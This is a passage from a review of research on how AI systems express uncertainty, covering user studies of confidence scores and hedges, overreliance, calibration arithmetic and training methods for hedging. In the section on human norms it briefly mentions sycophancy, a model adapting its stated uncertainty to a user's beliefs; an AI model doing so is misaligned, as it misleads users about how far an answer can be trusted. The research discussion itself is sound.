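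The label may have confused people. Most scores of this kind show confidence, not uncertainty, so someone who glanced at "87%" could easily have taken it as a good sign. But most people can't have read it that way, because those who saw the score reported using a web search for 53% of wrong answers and only 38% of right ones. Without a score, the figures were 57% and 48%, and that difference was not significant. The score may therefore have helped people choose which answers to check without helping them reach the right answer. The questions were hard, and one participant who reported checking carefully and feeling very confident got only half of them right.

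The display of reasoning steps was a diagram of the model's main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with a score. People who saw it checked less. They clicked a link for 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people who saw only the answer, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. One participant saw no need to check because the tool had already summarized the key information. People who saw the diagram accepted right and wrong answers at about the same rates as the group without scores, so the diagram arguably saved them some work. But the saved work would not be worth the missed errors wherever checking is likely to expose them.

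Highlighting uncertain words significantly increased agreement with the model overall, and people accepted more wrong answers and more right ones. The highlights were based on token probabilities, and a false sentence can consist almost entirely of predictable words, so an answer with few highlights may have looked safe. Some participants found the highlighting useful for deciding what to check, while others called it "visual noise".

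The single score and the diagram also made people less confident in their own final answers, although those answers were no more accurate. (The experiment can't separate the level of detail from the method, because each display used a different way of estimating uncertainty as well as a different design.)

First-person hedges did better in the earlier medical experiment than percentages did here, but that experiment also had more overreliance to reduce. Without hedges, people there accepted 67% of wrong answers, compared with 47% here. The difference in results therefore doesn't show that words work better than percentages.

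### High confidence in a wrong answer

A misleading confidence signal can do harm. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, had 184 people solve 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. After answering alone, they saw advice from a simulated AI system and could change their answer. The advice was right on half of the puzzles. It came with a statement that the system was highly, moderately or slightly confident, so the study tested words rather than numbers.

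On eight puzzles, confidence was high when the advice was right and low when it was wrong, and the advice raised people's accuracy by 20 percentage points. On seven puzzles, confidence was low when the advice was right and high when it was wrong, and accuracy rose by only 2 points. Fregosi and colleagues call these conditions "calibrated" and "miscalibrated", but they differ in whether low confidence marked the wrong advice, which is closer to discrimination.

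Confident errors led some people to abandon a right answer. Among those who started with the right answer and then saw wrong advice, 46 people switched for every 100 who held firm when the system was highly confident, compared with 14 when it was only slightly confident. Low confidence in right advice had an even stronger effect. People who started with a wrong answer rejected such advice about six times as often as they accepted it. When the system was highly confident in right advice, they rejected it about half as often as they accepted it.

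Misplaced doubt probably also did more harm than misplaced confidence in this experiment. People in a pilot study solved only about 26% of the puzzles alone, so confident errors could mislead only the few who would otherwise have been right, while needless doubt could keep many people from correcting a wrong answer. The balance would be different for users who know the subject well. All participants also saw the same puzzles in the same order, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the contrast between 20 points and 2.

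### Learning to correct a biased score

Users might be able to learn to adjust for misleading scores with practice. At first, people who saw overconfident scores in Li and Steyvers's experiment on practice accepted 62% of the AI system's wrong answers. By the end, they accepted only 19% of its wrong answers and 92% of its right ones. People learned about equally well when the system was underconfident, and the share of answers they judged correctly rose from 62% to 88%.

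To explain this learning, Li and Steyvers assume that a person translates the system's stated confidence *c* into a perceived chance *v* that the answer is right:

$$\ln\frac{v}{1-v}=b+w\,\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

Working with log-odds keeps *v* between 0 and 1. The intercept *b* is the person's general trust in the system, which moves all their estimates up or down. The slope *w* is their sensitivity to the score. If *w* is zero, they ignore the score, and if it is negative, they take high confidence as a sign of error.

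After each answer, the person learns whether it was right (*g* = 1) or wrong (*g* = 0) and adjusts both values in proportion to the surprise, *g* − *v*:

$$b_{\text{new}}=b+\alpha_b\,(g-v),\qquad w_{\text{new}}=w+\alpha_w\,(g-v)\,\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

The learning rates α_b and α_w set the size of the adjustments and can differ between right and wrong answers. Suppose someone starts with *b* = 0.6 and *w* = 0.7, close to the average starting values in the experiment, and the system's stated confidence is 90%. The log-odds of 90% are 2.20, so the person's estimate has log-odds of 0.6 + 0.7 × 2.20 = 2.14, or 89%. If the answer is wrong, *b* falls to 0.19 and *w* to 0.60, using the average learning rates for errors by the overconfident system (0.46 for trust and 0.05 for sensitivity). The next time the system's stated confidence is 90%, the person takes it to mean 82%.

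By the end, *b* had fallen to about −1.9 in this group and *w* had risen to about 2.8. With those values, a stated 60% means only a 32% chance of being right, and a stated 90% means 99%. People had learned to discount the scores in general and to pay more attention to the differences between them.

The reversed scores were much harder to learn because a person has to move *w* from a positive value to a negative one. In that group, 44% never managed this, while less than 15% failed to learn in each of the other groups. The average *w* of those 44% ended at about zero, so they had stopped using the scores. After wrong answers, those who did learn changed their sensitivity about 30 times as fast as those who didn't.

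Learning was unusually easy because the feedback was constant and the scores were highly informative. An ideal observer who knew how the scores worked could have judged 97% of the answers correctly. If the scores had an AUC of 0.75, about the same as the models' confidence in the experiments on matched wording, even an ideal observer would judge only 68% correctly when half of the answers are wrong. About a third of the feedback would then seem to contradict the correct rule. The task was harder than real life in one respect, because the colored dots were equal in number and people could not check the AI system's answers for themselves.

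Practice can work with words too, as the longer versions of the trivia game showed, although those players also got feedback every time.

### What people miss without feedback

Without feedback, most people don't notice that an AI's confidence score is biased. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people whether photos showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. On their own, people were right about 65% of the time. An AI that was right 70% of the time then gave its own answer with a confidence percentage, which averaged 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for the third.

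After ten practice photos without feedback, only 26% of people with the overconfident system recognized its overconfidence, and only 29% of those with the underconfident system recognized its underconfidence. Most thought the confidence was about right. On the next 30 photos, the well-calibrated system, whose average confidence was accurate, raised people's accuracy by 11.9 points, compared with 7.2 for the overconfident system and 6.5 for the underconfident one. People followed wrong advice 41% of the time with the overconfident system and 28% of the time with the well-calibrated one.

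The researchers then repeated the experiment with another 126 people. This time, they explained the system's bias before showing the practice photos and gave feedback on each practice photo. About three quarters of participants now recognized the bias. With the overconfident system, reliance on wrong advice fell from 41% to 32%, but people also rejected more correct advice, and their accuracy did not improve significantly more than before (8.0 points against 7.2). They also came to distrust the system's answers, although it was still right 70% of the time.

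This looks like blanket caution, which suggests that a warning such as "this model is overconfident" would not be enough. People need to know which scores to discount and by how much. Li and Steyvers' participants could learn this from 50 rounds of feedback on very informative scores, while people in the photo experiment had only ten rounds.

A displayed score can also affect how users judge themselves. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, found that people's confidence in their own decisions moved toward the AI system's stated confidence, and that this could persist after the system was removed. Immediate feedback on whether decisions were correct reduced the effect. This is worrying for error detection because a user's own doubt is one of the few defenses against a confident wrong answer.

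### Trust after a few confident errors

Feedback can also do harm, because people who discover confident errors may become wary of good answers. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) studied this with a betting game in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*. Players saw 60 invented questions, each with an AI system's answer and its confidence as a percentage. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgment and then learned the truth. The confidence scores were usually very informative. Right answers scored between 45% and 85% and wrong ones between 20% and 55%, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.96.

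After ten such questions, one group saw five wrong answers with confidence between 70% and 100%. The scores then went back to normal for the remaining 45 questions. This group bet 5 cents on average and judged 78% of answers correctly, compared with 7 cents and 89% in a group that saw no confident errors.

Dhuliawala and colleagues also varied the number of confident errors. The results for the last 20 questions show what remained long after the errors had stopped:

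| Confident errors | Average bet, last 20 questions | Correct judgments, last 20 questions | Winnings from question 19 on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.8¢ | 92% | 207¢ |
| 1 | 6.4¢ | 88% | 188¢ |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 82% | 193¢ |
| 5 | 5.3¢ | 90% | 158¢ |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 86% | 147¢ |
| 9 | 5.8¢ | 84% | 118¢ |

Players who had seen five errors eventually recovered to judge almost as many answers correctly as those who had seen none, but they still bet much less. The paper treats the bets as a measure of trust in the AI system, but they may be a better measure of players' trust in their own reading of the scores, since a player could also bet 10 cents that an answer was wrong.

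Five right answers with very low confidence reduced players' bets less than five confident errors did, but cost them nearly as much money. After the misleading scores stopped, players won about 4.2 cents per question if they had seen the low-confidence right answers, 4.0 cents if they had seen the confident errors, and 5.2 cents if they had seen neither.

Distrust also spread from one topic to another. In a version with both trivia and mathematics questions, the confident errors occurred in only one type. Average bets fell by 0.94 cents on that type and by 0.53 cents on the other, where the scores had been reliable throughout. A chatbot that is confidently wrong about history may therefore make users doubt a correct answer about arithmetic.

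## What would calibrated verbal uncertainty require?

Verbal uncertainty is calibrated for a listener if about 70% of the answers they hear as 70% likely to be right are right, and the same holds at every other level. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, define calibration this way, as a property of a model and a particular reader together. For a single answer, the condition is

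$$\Pr(\text{right}\mid L=p)=p$$

where *L* is the probability that the listener takes from the wording. The usual definition has the model's own number in place of *L*.

Accurate confidence and accurate wording don't guarantee each other. Suppose a model writes "likely" when its confidence is 80%, and 80% of those answers are right. Its confidence is accurate, but a listener who takes "likely" to mean 65% will check some answers needlessly. Now suppose the model writes "likely" when its confidence is 90%, but only 70% of those answers are right. The model is overconfident by 20 points, but a listener who takes "likely" to mean 70% isn't misled.

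*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that models assign higher numbers to probability phrases than people do. If a model chose phrases based on the numbers it assigns them, readers would therefore tend to think it less sure than it is. If the model was also overconfident, the two errors would partly cancel out.

Listeners also interpret the same word differently. In the earlier example, Ann hears "probably" as 60% and Ben hears it as 85%, so the word cannot be calibrated for both of them, however often the model is right when it says "probably".

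A developer can try to change how listeners read a phrase or change when the model uses it. Wang, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, took the second approach with radiologists. They compared 2,662 chest X-ray reports with reports on more detailed CT scans of the same patients. They took the meaning of each phrase from a survey of radiologists and represented it as a spread of probabilities instead of a single number. The radiologists who wrote the reports were generally underconfident with words like "possibly" and overconfident with words like "likely". The researchers then calculated which wording changes would most reduce calibration error. For edema, they recommended replacing "present" and "likely" with "may".

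Changing the words this way can correct what a phrase conveys on average, but it adds no information about which answers are wrong. The puzzle study by Poelitz and colleagues shows the same limit for numerical confidence. Rescaling GPT-4.1's token probabilities cut their calibration error from 0.44 to 0.16, while their AUC went from 0.64 to 0.62.

### Three hundred answers

Suppose that a model gives 300 answers and uses three phrases equally often:

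| Phrase | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 90 | 10 |
| "Fairly sure" | 60 | 40 |
| "Not sure" | 30 | 70 |

There are 180 right answers and 120 wrong ones, which make 21,600 pairs. For a listener who ranks the phrases correctly, the AUC is

$$\frac{90\times110+60\times70+\tfrac12(90\times10+60\times40+30\times70)}{21{,}600}=\frac{16{,}800}{21{,}600}\approx0.78$$

A listener who can't tell "sure" from "fairly sure" has one group of 150 right and 50 wrong answers, and another of 30 right and 70 wrong:

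$$\frac{150\times70+\tfrac12(150\times50+30\times70)}{21{,}600}=\frac{15{,}300}{21{,}600}\approx0.71$$

This second listener can still be perfectly calibrated by interpreting both stronger phrases as a 75% chance of being correct and "not sure" as a 30% chance. A listener's calibration, like a model's, does not guarantee good error detection. Band and colleagues use a score that rewards both calibration and error detection. It is the logarithm of the probability the listener gave to what turned out to be true, and its maximum is 0. A calibrated listener who distinguishes all three phrases averages −0.54, the one who merges the top two averages −0.58, and someone who gives every answer a 60% chance of being correct averages −0.67.

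Real models can produce a similar pattern. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) reports how often two models were right when they made claims from their own knowledge:

| Wording | Qwen model | Llama model |
|---|---|---|
| "I am confident", "certainly" | 80% of 626 | 71% of 1,025 |
| "I believe", "likely" | 42% of 120 | 51% of 484 |
| "Not sure", "possibly" | 28% of 99 | 30% of 237 |
| No hedge word | 59% of 1,758 | 61% of 712 |

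Both models were right more often when they used more confident phrases, but Qwen gave plain answers, with none of the phrases, two thirds of the time. A listener who knew that plain answers rank between "I am confident" and "I believe" in accuracy would distinguish right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.62 for Qwen and 0.63 for Llama. If the listener treated plain answers as confident ones, as players in the trivia game nearly did, the AUCs would fall to 0.55 and 0.61.

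### When a hedge is worth acting on

A hedge affects what a listener does only if it moves them across the point where checking pays. Suppose that accepting a wrong answer costs C_wrong, a check costs C_check, and a check always reveals the truth. A listener who thinks an answer has a probability *p* of being right expects to lose (1 − *p*) × C_wrong by accepting it. Accepting is cheaper than checking if

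$$p>1-\frac{C_{\text{check}}}{C_{\text{wrong}}}$$

If a wrong answer wastes ten minutes and a check takes two, the listener should check any answer that is less than 80% likely to be right. If the check takes five minutes, the threshold is 50%. Unreliable checks also lower the threshold, to 60% if the two-minute check catches only half of all errors.

Some answers are too doubtful to be worth checking. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds for doctors, one between withholding treatment and testing, and one between testing and treating. A chatbot's user could also discard some answers without checking them. If accepting a wrong answer or discarding a right one wastes ten minutes, and checking takes two, the user should discard answers with less than a 20% chance of being right, check those between 20% and 80%, and accept the rest.

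The costs determine which distinctions between phrases matter. This table applies the two check times to the 300 answers, leaving out the option to discard. It assumes that each listener knows how often the answers in each group they can distinguish are right:

| Listener | AUC | Total cost, two-minute checks | Total cost, five-minute checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees no hedges | 0.50 | 600 minutes | 1,200 minutes |
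| Distinguishes all three phrases | 0.78 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Can't tell "sure" from "fairly sure" | 0.71 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Can't tell "fairly sure" from "not sure" | 0.71 | 500 | 1,100 |

The last two listeners have the same AUC, but merging phrases hurts them in different situations. When checks are quick, the listener who merges "sure" and "fairly sure" hears both as 75% and checks all 300 answers, so the hedges save no time. The listener who merges the two weaker phrases would have checked the answers with those phrases anyway.

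Misreading a phrase matters for the same reason. If someone distinguishes all three phrases but hears "fairly sure" as 85%, they will accept those answers without a two-minute check. Their total time lost will be 700 minutes, which is more than if they saw no hedges, although their AUC is still 0.78. Hearing "fairly sure" as 70% instead of 60% would not increase the time lost, because both are below 80%.

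The main reason to aim for calibration at every confidence level, instead of at one threshold, is that a model rarely has information about how harmful different mistakes would be to a user. Band and colleagues cite a proof that fully calibrated forecasts let people correctly estimate the expected loss of any decision rule, whatever losses they assign to different outcomes.

### False alarms when errors are rare

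In the 300-answer example, "not sure" appears on 58% of wrong answers and 17% of right ones. If those two rates stay the same while the model improves, the phrase becomes a much weaker warning:

| Share of all answers that are wrong | Errors marked "not sure", per 1,000 answers | Right answers marked "not sure" | Checks per error found | Share of "not sure" answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
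| 40% | 233 | 100 | 1.4 | 30% |
| 10% | 58 | 150 | 3.6 | 72% |
| 5% | 29 | 158 | 6.4 | 84% |
| 1% | 6 | 165 | 29 | 97% |

Let *h* be the share of wrong answers with a hedge, *f* the share of right answers with one, and *e* the model's error rate. Checking hedged answers pays only if

$$\frac{e}{1-e}>\frac{f}{h}\times\frac{C_{\text{check}}}{C_{\text{wrong}}-C_{\text{check}}}$$

If checking an answer takes two minutes and an error wastes ten, "not sure" is worth acting on as long as at least one answer in 15 is wrong. A weaker signal stops being useful at a higher error rate. In the puzzle study, a rule that hedged whenever a model's uncertainty was above its median would have marked 57% to 68% of wrong moves and 41% to 48% of right ones. With the same check and error times, those hedges would stop being worth acting on once the error rate fell below a threshold somewhere between 13% and 17%.

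Improving a model's accuracy can ruin its calibration. A listener who learned that "not sure" means a 30% chance of being right will badly underestimate a newer model whose "not sure" answers are right 84% of the time. The developer would have to reserve the phrase for fewer answers or tell users that its meaning has changed.

### Why calibrated confidence can still mislead

Calibrated confidence may not be enough for good decisions, because users also have their own opinion of an answer. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, proved that some perfectly calibrated systems prevent a rational user from making the best decisions. By "rational" they mean that a user who accepts an answer would also accept it if either the system's confidence or their own were higher.

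An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that a model gives 800 answers with a stated confidence of 60% or 90%, and the user finds some of them plausible and others doubtful:

| Stated confidence | Right among answers the user doubts | Right among answers the user finds plausible | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 60% |
| 90% | 80 of 100 | 460 of 500 | 90% |
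| All answers | 80% | 83% | |

The model is perfectly calibrated, and the user's sense of plausibility is slightly informative overall. But at 60% confidence, the answers that seem plausible to the user are wrong more often than the ones that seem doubtful, perhaps because many of those questions involve popular misconceptions that the user shares. With five-minute checks, the user should accept the doubtful answers and check the plausible ones, which loses 700 minutes in total. A user who is rational in this sense can't do that, because it means trusting an answer more for seeming less plausible. Their best option is to accept all 200 answers, which loses 800 minutes.

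(Someone who had seen the table could sensibly follow the odd rule. The argument is that people are unlikely to discover it from experience.)

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call a system's confidence aligned with the user's if answers never become less likely to be right as either confidence rises. With perfect alignment, a rational user can make the best possible decisions. One way to achieve this is to calibrate the system separately for each level of the user's confidence. In the example, the system would state 80% for the doubtful answers and 40% for the plausible ones. To do this, it would need the user's own confidence in each answer, which a chatbot usually doesn't have.

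Their evidence from 471 people is suggestive, but the four tasks differed in many ways besides alignment. People with AI advice outperformed the AI alone only in the best-aligned task, naming the city in a photo. People also became surer of an outcome when the AI was more confident in it, even in tasks where this was a mistake.

In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) therefore ran an experiment with 703 people, 302 of whom only supplied data for adjusting the AI. Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the color of a card drawn from the pile. They then saw the AI's probability that the card was red and could change their guess. The AI was calibrated by design, and the researchers varied the alignment by biasing which cards people saw. In the least aligned group, people saw too few red cards when the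 pile's share of red was higher than the AI's probability, and too many when it was lower. So among piles with the same AI probability, those that showed people more red cards tended to contain fewer.

People whose first guess was not the pile's majority color ended up with the right color at least 15 percentage points more often in the two better-aligned groups than in the least aligned one. Better calibration can't explain this, because the AI's measured calibration error was lowest in the least aligned group (0.036, against 0.055 and 0.090). The groups also saw different cards, which might explain some of the difference.

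A fourth group avoids that problem. Its cards were biased in the same way as the least aligned group's, but the researchers had recalibrated the AI probabilities for each level of user confidence. Recalibration cut the largest alignment error from 0.20 to 0.12 but improved final guesses by only about 2 points. The evidence of any improvement was weak for people whose first guess was wrong. Alignment probably matters, but recalibrating this way has brought little benefit so far.

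Alignment may also make a system easier to learn. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) shows that with perfect alignment, the best rule is a cutoff on the AI's confidence for each level of the user's own confidence. If a user had three levels of confidence and the model used three phrases, the user would have to learn only three cutoffs instead of nine separate decisions, one for each combination. The proofs concern an ideal learner who finds out the truth after every decision, and all three papers use numerical confidence, so it is an open question whether hedges would produce the same gains.

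### Human norms or a fixed vocabulary?

*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* proposes that models should imitate how people communicate uncertainty. It holds that users will inevitably treat chatbots as people to some extent, and argues that imitation would reduce the resulting misunderstandings. A model should use similar expressions for similarly likely claims, adapt to the user's knowledge and tolerance for risk, choose between words and numbers to suit the situation, and explain why it is unsure. The paper also suggests judging calibration by what listeners do with an answer.

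The required consistency is clearly missing. The researchers asked six commercial models the same 250 trivia questions in different roles, such as an employee answering a boss or a suspect answering an interrogator, and calibration changed drastically between roles. When the models answered as a citizen addressing a monarch, they almost always expressed uncertainty, often in both words and numbers. In the neutral setting, most used only one of the two or neither.

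That result is also a reason not to copy people too closely. People normally hedge more to a superior, and those extra hedges have nothing to do with whether an answer is wrong. Models should instead copy the way each person uses a fairly stable vocabulary.

Personalization has a similar problem. If a model says "not sure" more readily to cautious users, they can't tell whether an error is more likely or would matter more. It would be clearer to use the phrase the same way for everyone and add that the answer is worth checking. Adapting to a user's beliefs also risks sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear. The paper cites a study in which a user's uncertainty influenced the model's.

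Models could instead use a short list of phrases with set meanings, like those on drug labels. A short list lets developers measure how often answers with each phrase are right, and users see each phrase often enough to learn what it means. Wang and colleagues found that models were better calibrated when they chose from a fixed list of 12 phrases than when they produced their own spread of probabilities for each answer. On science questions, GPT-4o's calibration error was 0.07 with phrases from the list and 0.18 with single probabilities.

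But GPT-4o had also supplied the meanings of those phrases. Models did worse with phrases whose meanings came from a survey of people. The survey meanings are closer to how a listener would understand the phrases, so the results support using a fixed list of phrases but not letting a model define them.

The two proposals are compatible if the fixed list is based on how people interpret the phrases. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) matches levels of model confidence to phrases using people's average interpretations, taken from a review of 35 expressions between "impossible" and "definite". A range printed beside each phrase would still help users whose interpretation is far from the average.

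## Can models be trained to hedge in ways listeners read correctly?

Training can make a model's hedges more useful to listeners. In the most direct test with people, training reduced the share of wrong answers that participants accepted from 76% to 41%, while the share of right answers they accepted hardly changed. But that test had only five participants, and most newer methods have been evaluated only by using other models to check whether the hedges matched the truth.

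### Early work without a listener

*Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration* (Mielke, Szlam and colleagues, 2020) studied BlenderBot, a chatbot built for small talk. BlenderBot answered 29% of trivia questions confidently, but only 14% of those answers were right. It got about 5% of all the questions right, so only about 1% of its other answers were right. Its tone therefore separated right answers from wrong ones quite well (an AUC of about 0.8), even though it was badly calibrated.

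Mielke and colleagues trained two components to fix this. A "calibrator" used the chatbot's internal activations to estimate how likely its answer was to be right. A second version of the chatbot then rewrote the answer to express that level of confidence, as in "I'm not sure, but my guess is Los Angeles". They report that this greatly improved calibration.

Lin, Hilton and Evans trained the model itself in 2022. *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) reports that they fine-tuned GPT-3, or trained it further on selected examples, using the average accuracy of its answers. This improved the calibration of its stated confidence. In both projects, the training signal depended on whether answers were right, not on how a listener would understand the wording.

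### Training on what a listener accepts

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues added a simulated listener. In their method, LACIE, a "speaker" model (Mistral 7B) first writes ten answers to each of 10,000 trivia questions and expresses its confidence in them. Another copy of Mistral 7B acts as the listener. The researchers tell it to pretend that it knows nothing about the world and to accept or reject each answer based only on the phrasing. They also delete the answer itself from the text, because the listener otherwise accepted most answers that it would have given too.

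They then rank answers to the same question. Right answers that the listener accepts and wrong answers that it rejects tie for first place, followed by right answers that it rejects, and then wrong answers that it accepts. This produces about 14,000 pairs of a better and a worse answer. A training method called direct preference optimization uses these pairs to shift the speaker toward the better answers. Ordinary preference training tends to discourage hedges, but this ranking rewards them when the answer is wrong.

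When asked which Michelle Pfeiffer film got a boost from the song "Gangsta's Paradise", the untrained model confidently named the wrong film. The trained model was also wrong, but it wrote that it thought the film was a Batman movie and that it was "not too sure".

To test the method on people, the researchers took 100 trivia questions, half of which the untrained model had answered correctly. Five crowdworkers accepted or rejected the answers of both models without looking anything up. The results leave out questions whose answers they already knew:

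| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31 of 37 (84%) | 32 of 42 (76%) | 8 points |
| After training | 30 of 37 (81%) | 17 of 41 (41%) | 40 points |

This is selective caution. The gap after training corresponds to an AUC of 0.70, about what Steyvers and colleagues got by matching wording to confidence. Some of the improvement may come from the trained model giving many more answers such as "I don't know", which leave a listener nothing to accept.

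### Rewarding a reader's forecast

Band and colleagues trained a model, Llama 2 7B, to express confidence throughout a paragraph. Before this training, the model wrote eight paragraphs on the same topic, and Claude 2 merged them into one summary. The summary stated a claim more confidently when more of the eight paragraphs made it. Llama then learned to write such summaries directly.

The second step is reinforcement learning. The model writes a paragraph about the topic of a trivia question, and a simulated reader uses it to assign a probability to each possible answer. The reward is the reader's logarithmic score, as in the 300-answer example. In one paragraph, the trained model gave a 70% chance that mutations in the HEXA gene cause Tay-Sachs disease. This is correct, so the reward would be ln 0.7 ≈ −0.36. In another, it gave only a 25% chance that Hiram Percy Maxim invented the silencer.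 This is also correct, so the reward would be ln 0.25 ≈ −1.39. If a paragraph leaves out the right answer, the reward is about −9.2, because the researchers treat that answer's probability as 0.0001.

Ten crowdworkers read paragraphs on 1,008 trivia questions and, ignoring their own knowledge, gave the probability that each paragraph conveyed for its top answer. Their calibration error was 0.12 for paragraphs from the trained model and 0.40 for paragraphs from a version of Llama trained only to be accurate. The first training step, which used the summaries, reduced the error to 0.16 on its own, so it accounted for most of the improvement.

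The accuracy-trained model's error of 0.40 is easy to beat, because readers took its plain paragraphs as certain and 40% of its answers were wrong. The model trained to hedge used a wide range of confidence levels, and its accuracy was close to each of them, so its low error did not come from giving every answer the same confidence. Readers did not accept or reject answers, so there are no separate acceptance rates for correct and incorrect ones.

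The trained model usually expressed its confidence in the key answer as a percentage, so the experiment is better evidence that models can learn to give readers accurate forecasts than that they can do so with words like "probably".

### A phrase as a spread of probabilities

Words are harder to work with than percentages. In their work on radiologists' reports, Wang and colleagues treat each phrase as a probability distribution. "Maybe", for example, could have the density 6*p*(1 − *p*), which peaks at 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. (Unlike the membership curves from the spinner experiments, this distribution gives the chance that the speaker means each probability.) When they calculate calibration error, they split an answer with "maybe" across several bins. With five equal bins, the shares from lowest to highest would be about 10%, 25%, 30%, 25% and 10%.

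The method then works out which phrases to replace. For each pair of phrases *k* and *l*, it calculates

$$C_{kl}=\frac{1}{a_k}\bigl(\text{ECE}_{k\to l}-\text{ECE}\bigr)$$

where *a*ₖ is the share of answers that use phrase *k*, and the first ECE is the calibration error if phrase *l* replaced it everywhere. A negative value means that the replacement helps. An algorithm then looks for the combination of replacements that lowers the error most without changing the overall mix of phrases too much. It might recommend changing 30% of a model's uses of "likely" to "maybe".

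The method uses only the phrase, so it picks that 30% at random, which can make errors harder to detect. Suppose a model uses "likely" in 100 answers, 70 of them right, and "maybe" in another 100, 40 of them right. Randomly changing 30 of the "likely" answers to "maybe" would lower the AUC from 0.65 to 0.61.

Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, avoid this by choosing phrases separately for each answer. In the version that worked best, the model answers a question 20 times. If 14 of the answers agree, its confidence is a distribution with a mean of 70%. The next step corrects the mean, μ, for overconfidence or underconfidence:

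$$\mu'=\sigma\bigl(w\,\text{logit}(\mu)+b\bigr)$$

Here σ turns log-odds back into a probability, and the researchers fit *w* and *b* to questions with known answers. With invented values of *w* = 0.8 and *b* = −0.5, 70% becomes 54%. The system then finds the five phrases whose distributions are closest to the corrected one, and a language model rewrites the answer using them. The original model needs no further training.

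As long as *w* is positive, the correction keeps the answers in the same order, so any ability to separate right answers from wrong ones must come from how much the 20 answers agree.

### Learning from human ratings

*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* describes a large collection of human ratings that could be used to train models on how people read hedges. Four language models wrote sentences such as "I'd guess that Ken Noda was 20", at five levels of confidence. Five crowdworkers rated how confident each of 10,000 sentences sounded, from 0 to 100. The researchers trained a small "mapper" model on some of these ratings to predict how confident a sentence sounds. Its typical error on new sentences was about 7 points, compared with about 14 for GPT-5.

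At each level of confidence, the researchers discarded ratings more than one standard deviation from the average of their most reliable raters. They kept only 12,762 of the 50,000 ratings. This filtering probably makes reading hedges look easier than it is, because the mapper was trained on ratings from readers who largely agreed with each other.

They also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to hedge. They measured how much its answers to 200 questions varied, then trained it on sentences from other models that expressed the matching level of confidence. On one set of new questions, NQ-Open, the trained model hedged much better than the original model did when told to hedge (an AUC of 0.73 against 0.57). On the harder SimpleQA, the source of the 200 training questions, telling the original model to hedge worked better (0.66 against 0.58). Instructions alone helped some models much more than others. On SimpleQA,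 they raised the AUC of Claude Sonnet 4's hedges from 0.62 to 0.82, but GPT-5's only from 0.50 to 0.53.

### Rewarding accurate self-assessment

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, reward a model for stating its confidence accurately and for correctly estimating how accurately it has done so. The model writes several responses to a question, with a confidence score for each sentence. The main reward depends on how closely the scores match the consistency of the model's answers across repeated attempts. Smaller rewards cover correctness, calibration and format.

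The model also predicts what share of its scores are close to the mark. If its prediction is *F*_pred and the real share is *F*_gold, the quality of its self-assessment is

$$Z=1-(F_{\text{pred}}-F_{\text{gold}})^2$$

When a response has better confidence scores than the average response to the same question, the method multiplies that advantage by 1 + *Z*. Suppose that three of a response's four scores are close, so *F*_gold is 0.75. If the model predicted 0.85, the multiplier is 1.99. If it predicted 0.15, the multiplier is 1.64. Training therefore reinforces good responses more strongly when the model also predicted *F*_gold accurately. After training, another language model replaces the scores with suitable hedges.

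On a scale from 0 to 1, the average match between hedges and consistency rose from 0.60 to 0.82 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.54 to 0.83 for Qwen3-8B. GPT-5 scored 0.61 with a special prompt. Like Yona and colleagues' faithfulness score, this score compares hedges with consistency, not correctness. People compared the hedged answers with those from *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* and preferred the new ones at least 95% of the time for naturalness, helpfulness and two other qualities, but they did not try to tell right answers from wrong ones.

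### Transfer and side effects

The methods are hard to rank because the studies used different models, questions and judges. These are their results against the truth, leaving out Liu and colleagues, whose main measure is consistency:

| Method | Judge of the wording | AUC without and with the method | Calibration error without and with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| LACIE, Mistral 7B | Simulated listener | 0.54 and 0.74 | 0.15 and 0.12 |
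| LACIE, Mistral 7B | Five people | 0.54 and 0.70 | – |
| Band and colleagues, Llama 2 7B | Ten people | – | 0.40 and 0.12 |
| Hedge fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B on NQ-Open | Mapper | 0.50 and 0.73 | 0.44 and 0.28 |
| Hedge fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B on SimpleQA | Mapper | 0.48 and 0.58 | 0.78 and 0.76 |
| Yeh and colleagues, five models | Three language models | – | 45% to 59% lower |

Most of the methods still help on new subjects, though often less. With Claude as the reader, Band and colleagues' model had a calibration error of 0.11 on trivia, 0.21 on science exam questions and 0.34 on biomedical questions. The model trained for accuracy did much worse on all three (0.37, 0.44 and 0.62). When Yeh and colleagues fitted their correction on one set of questions and used it on another, calibration error fell by 30% to 62%.

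Liu and colleagues provide the clearest case of training that failed to transfer. Reinforcement learning without the self-assessment part raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.53 to 0.75 on the training dataset, but its average over ten datasets fell from 0.54 to 0.51. With self-assessment, the model scored at least 0.82 on each of the ten.

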